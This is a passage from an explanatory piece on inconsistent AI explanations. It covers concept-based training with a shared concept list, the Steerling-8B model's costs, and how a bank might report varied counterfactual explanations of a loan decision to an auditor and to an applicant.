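Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. If two training runs use the same list of concepts, their concepts don't need to be matched afterwards, whereas the features of two sparse autoencoders do. Madsen and colleagues present this as an answer to the deeper problem that two equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations of the same input.

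A shared list makes such contradictions easy to see, but it doesn't prevent them. One run could attribute an answer mainly to one concept and the next run to another, and both attributions could be correct for their own models. Many other lists are also possible, although reporting ρ(y) at least shows how much this one leaves out. Madsen and colleagues point out that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender. With a shared vocabulary, every run would then use the same incomplete label.

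The method can't explain an existing model, because the concepts have to be part of the training. According to Guide Labs, the extra layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters, and Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

### Reporting the distribution

A provider can also keep the variation and report it. Alice might learn that 60 of 100 runs named her savings and 40 named her credit history. Many readers would mistake these numbers for the weight of each reason in the decision. If the explanations are counterfactuals, the provider can avoid this problem by running each one through the classifier, dropping those that don't change the decision, and showing the rest as alternatives without percentages.

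Finding rare alternatives takes many runs. If a valid counterfactual appears in 5% of runs, the chance of missing it is 36% with 20 runs and 5% with 60. The runs should come from several separately trained generators, because any one of them may have collapsed, but training several takes a long time for an explainer like StylEx.

An auditor can use all the runs, including counterfactuals that change someone's sex or age, which may reveal bias, but an applicant like Alice needs a few options she can act on. The bank could store every run for the auditor and choose Alice's options by a rule it published before she applied, such as picking the smallest valid change for each feature she can alter.
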